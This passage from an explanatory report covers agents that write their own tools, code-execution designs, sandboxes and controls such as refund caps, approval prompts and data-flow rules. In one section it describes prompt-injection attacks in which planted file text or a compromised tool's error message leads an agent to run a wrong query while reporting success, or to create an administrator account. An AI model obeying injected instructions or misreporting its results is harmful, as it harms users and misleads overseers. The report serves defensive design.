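Even simple tools can improve on standard commands. The command `sed`, which replaces text in a file, reports success even when it cannot find the text to replace, so an agent may treat an unchanged file as corrected. One of the agent's own editing tools printed a warning in that situation. Another searched the code, skipping irrelevant folders and showing only the first 20 matches, which kept the results short enough to be useful.

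The rise from 62% to 76% is a difference of seven problems out of 50, and it overstates the usual benefit. On the full set of 500 problems, the same model improved from 70.6% to 75.4%, and three other models gained between 3.2 and 3.4 points. The lead on SWE-Bench Pro is about 16 problems out of 731, and the researchers took the rival agent's score from published results instead of running both agents side by side.

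It's also unclear how much of the gain came from the tools. When the agent could make tools but received no reminder after each step, it solved 64% of the 50 problems and made an average of 2.92 tools. With the reminder, it made only slightly more tools, 3.28 on average, but solved 76% of the problems. The reminder may have led to better tools, or pausing to review its progress may have helped the agent directly. Testing an agent that is reminded to reflect but can't make tools would help separate these effects.

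GPT-5-Nano, a weak model, fell from 44% to 14% on the 50 problems when it tried to make tools, because it misunderstood their purpose and often got stuck in a loop. Together with the building study, this result suggests that weak models can struggle both to make their own tools and to use other people's.

These scores are a year old, and stronger models have replaced the ones in the study. More recent agents also revise prepared material during the task. In *How Well Do Agentic Skills Work in the Wild*, Claude Opus 4.6 searched for public skills and adapted them to each task, which raised its pass rate on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, from 57.7% to 65.5%. Newer models can presumably write better tools than the 2025 models could, but they may also need tools less, as the stronger model in the building study did.

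### Does feedback explain the conflicting results?

The results may conflict because a model that writes a tool before a task has only its own knowledge to use, while one that writes it during the task can run the tool, see what happens and correct it. Most of the results fit this pattern.

| Study | When the model wrote | What it could learn from | Effect compared with writing nothing |
|---|---|---|---|
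| Li and colleagues | Before the task | The task's files | −8.1 to −11.5 points |
| Bek and colleagues | At the start of the task | The task description | +0.5 points |
| Huang | Before the task | Background research | −0.8 points |
| Lin and colleagues | After a successful run | The record of that run | +6.5 points (MUSE-Autoskill) |
| *Live-SWE-agent* | During the task | The result of every step | +3.2 to +4.8 points |
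| *BIM Information Extraction Through LLM-based Adaptive Exploration* | Before deployment | Questions with known answers | −0.6 points (stronger model), −1.9 (weaker) |

The building study is the exception, since its pipeline had plenty of feedback and its tools still didn't help. But the agents without tools also got feedback, because they could run code, look at the output and try again. When the stronger model could run only one program per question, its accuracy fell from 56.0% to 19.1%, below the 25.7% that the weaker model scored with repeated attempts. The agents could already get this valuable feedback during the task, so a tested tool had less to add.

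The studies in the table also differ in their tasks, models and methods, so the pattern could have other causes. *VeriHarness* (2026) provides a more controlled comparison. It tests a model that uses a library of skills to check and correct an agent's work, and it changes only the library while keeping the model and procedure the same. One library began empty, and the model added skills after reading its failures on practice tasks and a grader's comments on each item.

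On new tasks, the library that began empty raised scores by 11.0 points on one benchmark and 5.7 on another. It outperformed a human-written library, so good feedback mattered more here than human authorship. Improving the human-written library in the same way added 6.8 and 3.7 points to its scores and gave the best results.

The survey *Dynamic Agent Skills* (2026) similarly finds that libraries that check a skill before saving it usually outperform those that accept whatever the agent proposes. One system in the survey, SkillOpt, accepts a change only if it improves results on cases held back for testing. Amazon's tool maker also wrote more correct tools when it could learn from recorded runs and failed tests.

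The kind of feedback also matters. The script that got an object's mass wrong by a factor of 1,000 ran without an error, so only someone who knew roughly what the object should weigh could have caught the mistake. The grader in *VeriHarness* provided that kind of information, and software projects often have tests that an agent can run. Without such feedback, repeated revision may not keep improving a skill. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* (2026) cites an experiment in which a model revised its skills over four rounds using records of an agent's runs, and accuracy rose and then fell.

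Self-written tools and skills therefore seem to help only in some cases, when the model can find out whether its results were right and when the agent could not easily work out the same thing during the task.

### An experiment to separate the causes

The curated skills in SkillsBench differed from the self-written ones in at least three ways. People had written or selected them, other people had reviewed them, and the reviewers had tried them with agents. The 16.6-point gain could come from one or more of these differences.

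A better experiment would vary the three separately:

1. An expert or a model writes the tool.
2. A person reviews and corrects it, or nobody does.
3. The author works without running the tool, sees only its output, or sees its output and the correct answer.

This gives 2 × 2 × 3 = 12 versions of each tool. All 12 should follow the same specification, and the same agent should use them on new tasks. The agent should receive each tool directly, so that a failure to find it does not count against its author. Another group of agents should have no prepared tool but be able to write code, as in the building study. Several experts and several runs of the model should write each tool, because a single unusually good or bad author could distort the result. Huang's findings, for instance, depend on only four skills.

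Reviewers would need the same restrictions as authors. If a reviewer could run a tool but its author could not, the experiment would not separate the effect of review from the effect of feedback.

Two studies have tried parts of this design, but neither isolates the effect of human review. *VISE* (2026) keeps the task, scripts, instructions and record of an earlier run the same, and varies the feedback a model receives while it revises a skill. *How Feedback-Free Self-Evolution Reshapes Agent Skills* starts with skills written by experts and has a model rewrite them without feedback.

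Review and feedback from known answers may also partly replace each other. Suppose 60% of model-written tools are correct with neither, 75% with review alone, 85% with known answers alone and 87% with both. Review then adds 15 points for a team without known answers, but only two for a team with them. The second team's reviewers would do more good by looking for faults that known answers cannot reveal, such as security weaknesses and unnecessary access, so the experiment should count those faults as well as correct results.

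## Can a sandbox replace review?

A sandbox can replace part of a review. It keeps unreviewed code, however badly written, away from files, networks and credentials that the code doesn't need. But it doesn't check whether the code does what the user wanted, so a faulty program can still do harm with the data and functions it is allowed to use.

### The case for running code unreviewed

Suppose the factory's agent runs its code in a sandbox that holds a copy of yesterday's error counts and has no network connection. A prompt injection might lead the agent to write a program that sends the data elsewhere, but it would fail without a connection. A program that deleted the data would delete only the copy. The main remaining risk is a wrong answer, and for many questions the manager can tolerate an occasional mistake.

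Sandboxes also reduce the number of decisions people have to make. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts in Claude Code by 84% in internal use. The figure doesn't measure harm avoided. Still, testers in Anthropic's later experiment stopped only 13.6% of dangerous commands, so a limit that software enforces on every command could easily protect users better than the prompts it replaces.

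The other main argument is that nobody can write a tool for every request. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, lets other programs control its products through more than 2,500 operations. It first built MCP servers for individual products, each with a fixed set of tools, but Carey writes in *Code Mode* that no collection of hand-maintained servers could keep up. The company's newer server has only two tools. One searches the descriptions of the operations, and the other runs code that calls them. Their definitions use about 1,000 tokens, compared with 1.17 million for a server with a tool for each operation.

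### Combining approved functions with new code

Builders can also mix the two designs by approving a set of functions and letting the agent write code that combines them. Varda and Pai introduced Cloudflare's version in an earlier article, also called *Code Mode* (2025). It works as follows:

1. Developers choose the tools the agent may use. Software converts the tools' definitions into a programming interface, a set of functions that a program can call by name.
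2. The model receives the descriptions of these functions and a single tool, which runs code.
3. When a request arrives, the model writes a program that calls the functions and processes their results.
4. The program runs in a new sandbox with no internet access. Each function call goes to supervising software outside the sandbox, which adds any password or key and passes the call to the real service. The program never holds the key, so it cannot leak it.
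5. The model receives only what the program prints, and the software discards the sandbox.

Suppose the factory has approved `machines_over_threshold` and a function that returns the number of days since a machine's last service. The manager asks which of yesterday's problem machines have gone more than 90 days without a service. Nobody wrote a tool for that question, but the agent can answer it with three lines of code.

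```python
for machine in machines_over_threshold("north", "2026-12-04"):
    if days_since_service(machine) > 90:
        print(machine)
```

The approved function still determines what "exceeded" means, so the agent can make mistakes only in the few lines it adds.

The program can call only the approved functions, unlike an instruction passed to `run_command` in the earlier example. However, an attacker who influences the program could combine those functions in ways nobody expected.

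However, existing controls may stop working. *DADL* (2026), which describes a similar system, points out that some MCP software attaches permissions and approval prompts to individual tools. Once the agent has only one tool for running code, that software can no longer distinguish a harmless lookup from a payment. Builders therefore need to enforce the rules where each function call leaves the sandbox. According to Cloudflare's *How Code Mode works*, the company's system does this by intercepting every call before it reaches the service.

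### How much the mixed design saves

When an agent calls tools one at a time, every result passes through the model before reaching the next tool. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* (November 2025) gives the example of copying a meeting transcript from Google Drive into a sales database. The model has to read the transcript and write it again, which could add 50,000 tokens for a two-hour meeting. A program can copy the text without the model reading it.

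The article reports that loading only the tool definitions an agent needs reduces token use by 98.7%, from 150,000 to 2,000. This is one illustration from a company that sells the technology, and it involves a very large number of tools. Red Hat, a software company, measured a smaller saving. In its *Code execution with MCP* (2026), an agent with 38 tools did the same multi-step task by calling tools directly and by writing code. Writing code cut what Red Hat calls token overhead by 53%, but it took 15 calls, including retries and calls to find out what tools existed. Calling tools directly took 10, with no failures.

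Larger experiments suggest that the benefit depends on the model and on how well the functions are documented. In *Beyond Plain MCP*, Rai (2026) published an analysis plan, then gave three models 119 tasks in a simulated company with 42 tools. Writing code used 70% to 90% fewer tokens than calling tools directly. Rai then removed the descriptions of what each function returns and reran the code-writing agents.

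| Model | Tasks solved with direct calls | With code | With code, return values not described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-27B | 85.7% | 99.2% | 97.5% |
| Gemma-4-26B | 86.6% | 89.1% | 66.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 36.1% | 55.5% | 16.0% |

Without the descriptions, two of the three models did worse with code than with direct calls. The model has to write code that uses a function's result before it has seen one, so it needs to know in advance whether it will get a list or a single number. The sample interface that Varda and Pai published described the functions' inputs but left their outputs almost completely unspecified. A reviewer who approves functions for this design should check that the descriptions cover both inputs and outputs.

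*The Bitter Lesson of Tool Calling* (Patel, Sen and colleagues, 2026) compared the two methods on 309 tasks and found that 11 of 14 models did at least as well with code. The other three, all from OpenAI, did 20 to 27 percentage points worse because they wrote line breaks incorrectly and many of their programs crashed.

An agent that writes the whole program in advance also can't revise its plan after each result, as an agent that makes one call at a time can. Felendler, Gandhi and colleagues (2026), in *From Tool Orchestration to Code Execution*, found that code-writing agents sometimes did worse on tasks that involved three servers, for example because the program left out a condition. They tested GPT-4o and two versions of GPT-4.1, which are now old, and newer models may plan better.

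None of these token counts includes the overhead of the sandbox. Anthropic warns in its article that agent-written code needs a secure environment, resource limits and monitoring, which add work and security concerns that direct tool calls avoid. It advises builders to weigh both against the savings.

### What a sandbox stops

A sandbox needs to restrict both files and network connections, because a gap in one restriction can undo the other. *Beyond permission prompts* explains that a program with open network access could send out any private key it can read, and a program that can change files anywhere could alter the system to give itself network access. Builders can also limit how long a program runs and how many calls it makes, as *DADL* does, so an endless loop doesn't tie up the computer or flood a service with requests.

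These limits apply only to what runs inside the sandbox. In the mixed design, the approved functions run outside it, where they have the keys and access that the program lacks. If the factory approves the archive tool that can overwrite files in the wrong folder, a sandboxed program can call it and cause the same damage as before. The functions therefore need a security review at least as careful as in a fixed toolset.

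A sandbox can have security flaws. Red Hat's system could run Python in Pyodide, a version of Python designed for web browsers, which provide much of the protection. Red Hat ran it on a server instead and found that a program could get from Python into the server's own software, read the keys stored there and send them out. The company fixed this by blocking the modules that made the connection. Its other sandbox, a container with no network access, did not have the problem. Isolation can also fail when someone configures it wrongly, as Anthropic acknowledged in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026).

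Anthropic's documentation for Claude Code warns that a sandbox reduces the impact of a breach without eliminating the risk. It says that code with network access can still leak any data the agent can read, and that code with permission to change a project can still damage it. *Beyond permission prompts* claims that sandboxing leaves even a successful prompt injection "fully isolated", but the documentation is the better guide because an agent usually needs some access to be useful.

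### What gets through

Felendler and colleagues tested attacks that did not require a program to break out of its sandbox. In one, they planted an instruction in a file that the agent read while looking for tools. The user asked who had access to a certain door, and the agent wrote a query for everyone without access. The query ran normally, and the agent reported success. This attack also worked on agents that called tools one at a time.

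In another attack, a compromised tool returned an error message with instructions to create an administrator account. The agent rewrote its program after the error, as it would after any crash, and the new program created the account and gave the account access to the doors. Both actions used functions the agent was allowed to call. The researchers blocked all their attacks by checking the code before it ran and the results afterwards. They did not test these defences against attackers who knew about them.

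Harm like this doesn't require an attacker. Suppose a shop approves two functions. `list_deliveries` returns the deliveries made between two dates, and `refund` returns the full price of one order to the customer who paid for it. Developers have tested both thoroughly. A manager asks the agent to refund everyone whose order arrived late last week, and the agent writes this program:

```python
for order in list_deliveries("2026-11-23", "2026-11-29"):
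    if order.delivered != order.promised:   # wrong: should be >
        refund(order.id)
```

The filter matches every order that did not arrive on the promised day, including early ones. If 60 of the week's 2,000 orders were late and 700 were early, the program refunds 760 customers instead of 60. At $40 an order, the shop wrongly pays out $28,000.

The sandbox doesn't block the program, because it reads only permitted data, calls only approved functions and finishes without an error. Each refund also looks normal by itself, since it goes to a real customer for the correct price. The fault is in the new, untested line of code that connects the two functions. One test with an early delivery would have exposed it.

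### Limits on amounts and rates

Builders can add controls outside the sandbox that apply to every program, including programs no one has read. In the refund example, the effect of these controls depends on what they limit.

| Control | Wrong refunds | Money lost |
|---|---|---|
| None | 700 | $28,000 |
| No single refund above $500 | 700 | $28,000 |
| No more than 100 refunds per program | About 92 | About $3,700 |
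| A person approves the full list first | None if the person notices the error, otherwise 700 | $0 or $28,000 |

The cap on single refunds has no effect here because every order costs $40. The limit of 100 refunds would let a correct program finish, since only 60 orders were late. It would stop the faulty program after about an eighth of its refunds, which reduces the loss but doesn't prevent it.

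A cap on single refunds does help with other mistakes. In *Progressive Skill Discovery as Access Control for Tool-Using LLM Agents*, Stettler, Girardet and colleagues (2026) simulated a customer who demanded a $1,200 refund when the agent should have passed the request to a person. Without a limit on the refund tool, the agents paid a refund in 54 of 60 trials. With a $500 cap, no refund exceeded $500 in 60 trials, but in nine the agent wrongly paid out $500.

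In a separate test, agents were supposed to offer two other remedies before giving a refund. Agents with direct access to the tools refunded too early in 9 of 30 trials. When software refused refunds until the earlier steps were complete, none did so. The researchers work for the company that makes the system they tested. Their agents called tools instead of writing programs, but the software enforces such rules on each call, so they would also apply to calls from a program.

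Limits that work for one agent may be too loose for many agents together. *The Irreversibility Budget* (2026) gives the example of a company with 50 purchasing agents, each of which may place orders of up to $50,000. The company can tolerate $250,000 of exposure in a day, so six agents each placing a $50,000 order that day would exceed it. This could plausibly happen, because a single price alert or prompt injection can lead many agents to place the same order at once. The company therefore needs a shared limit that counts every agent's orders.

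### Confirming actions that people can't undo

Cloudflare's system can require approval for particular functions. When a program calls one, the system stops the program and shows a person the function and its inputs. After approval, it reruns the program from the beginning, using recorded results for the earlier calls so that no action happens twice, and then carries out the approved action.

If the shop required approval for each call to `refund`, the manager would first see a single order number, which isn't enough to tell that the filter is wrong. Another 759 prompts would follow, and few people would read them all. A better design would replace `refund` with a function that takes the whole list and shows the manager the number of orders and the total cost. A manager who expected about 60 refunds would probably stop when asked to approve 760.

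People should see such a prompt before the first irreversible action. In Cloudflare's system, rejecting an action ends the program but leaves its earlier actions in place. A separate rollback can reverse them, most recent first, but only where a developer has written a way to undo that kind of action. Even then, the outside world may have changed. The shop could ask 700 customers to return their refunds, but some would refuse and others would have spent the money.

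### Rules on where data may flow

Suppose the shop's agent can also read complaints and send emails. Someone could write a complaint that tells the agent to email them the customer list, and the agent could do so using only permitted functions. The builders could prevent this with a rule that each customer's data may be sent only to that customer.

To enforce such a rule, the software must track where each piece of data came from. *CaMeLoT* (2026) describes how an existing system, CaMeL, does this. One model plans the task, while a separate, restricted model handles untrusted text such as the complaint. The software labels data by source and checks the labels whenever the program calls a tool. It could then allow an email address from the customer's account but reject one that appeared in a complaint. Because each check covers only one call, this approach doesn't easily enforce rules about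 the whole task, such as that every complaint must eventually get a reply.

Builders can also keep private data away from the model. Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP* describes software that replaces email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders before the model sees them. The software restores the real values when the program passes them to another approved service. The model can therefore move customer records from a spreadsheet to a sales database without seeing those details.

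Neither method would have stopped the wrong refunds, because the order data came from a trusted source and the money went to the customers who had paid.

### When temporary code becomes a tool

An agent that makes a tool for a single task, as in *Live-SWE-agent*, can discard it afterwards. But working code is often worth keeping, and Anthropic's article suggests that agents save it as reusable functions and build up a toolbox. The article doesn't mention any review before an agent saves a function.

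The sandbox limits a saved program in the same way as a temporary one, but a fault in a saved program repeats whenever the agent reuses it. If the shop's agent saves its program as `refund_late_deliveries`, the wrong filter will match early orders every week. If a prompt injection influenced the program, the attacker's instructions can also affect later requests that don't involve the injected text.

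It is also convenient to review a program when it is saved, because nobody is waiting for an answer and only programs worth reusing need review. The reviewer has the inputs and results of at least one real run, and can ask the manager whether 760 refunds was plausible.

Cloudflare's system separates running code from saving it. Its documentation says "The model does not promote its own code", so the developer's application has to save a program before the agent can find and reuse it. The documentation tells developers to review the run first, but the software doesn't enforce this. It will save a program that failed, and an application could save every program automatically. By default, the software also starts deleting the records of finished runs once there are more than 50, so a team that reviews programs monthly may need to keep the records longer.

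Before adding `refund_late_deliveries` to the library, someone should replace its fixed dates with inputs, define "late" in a specification and run the same tests on it as on any other new tool.
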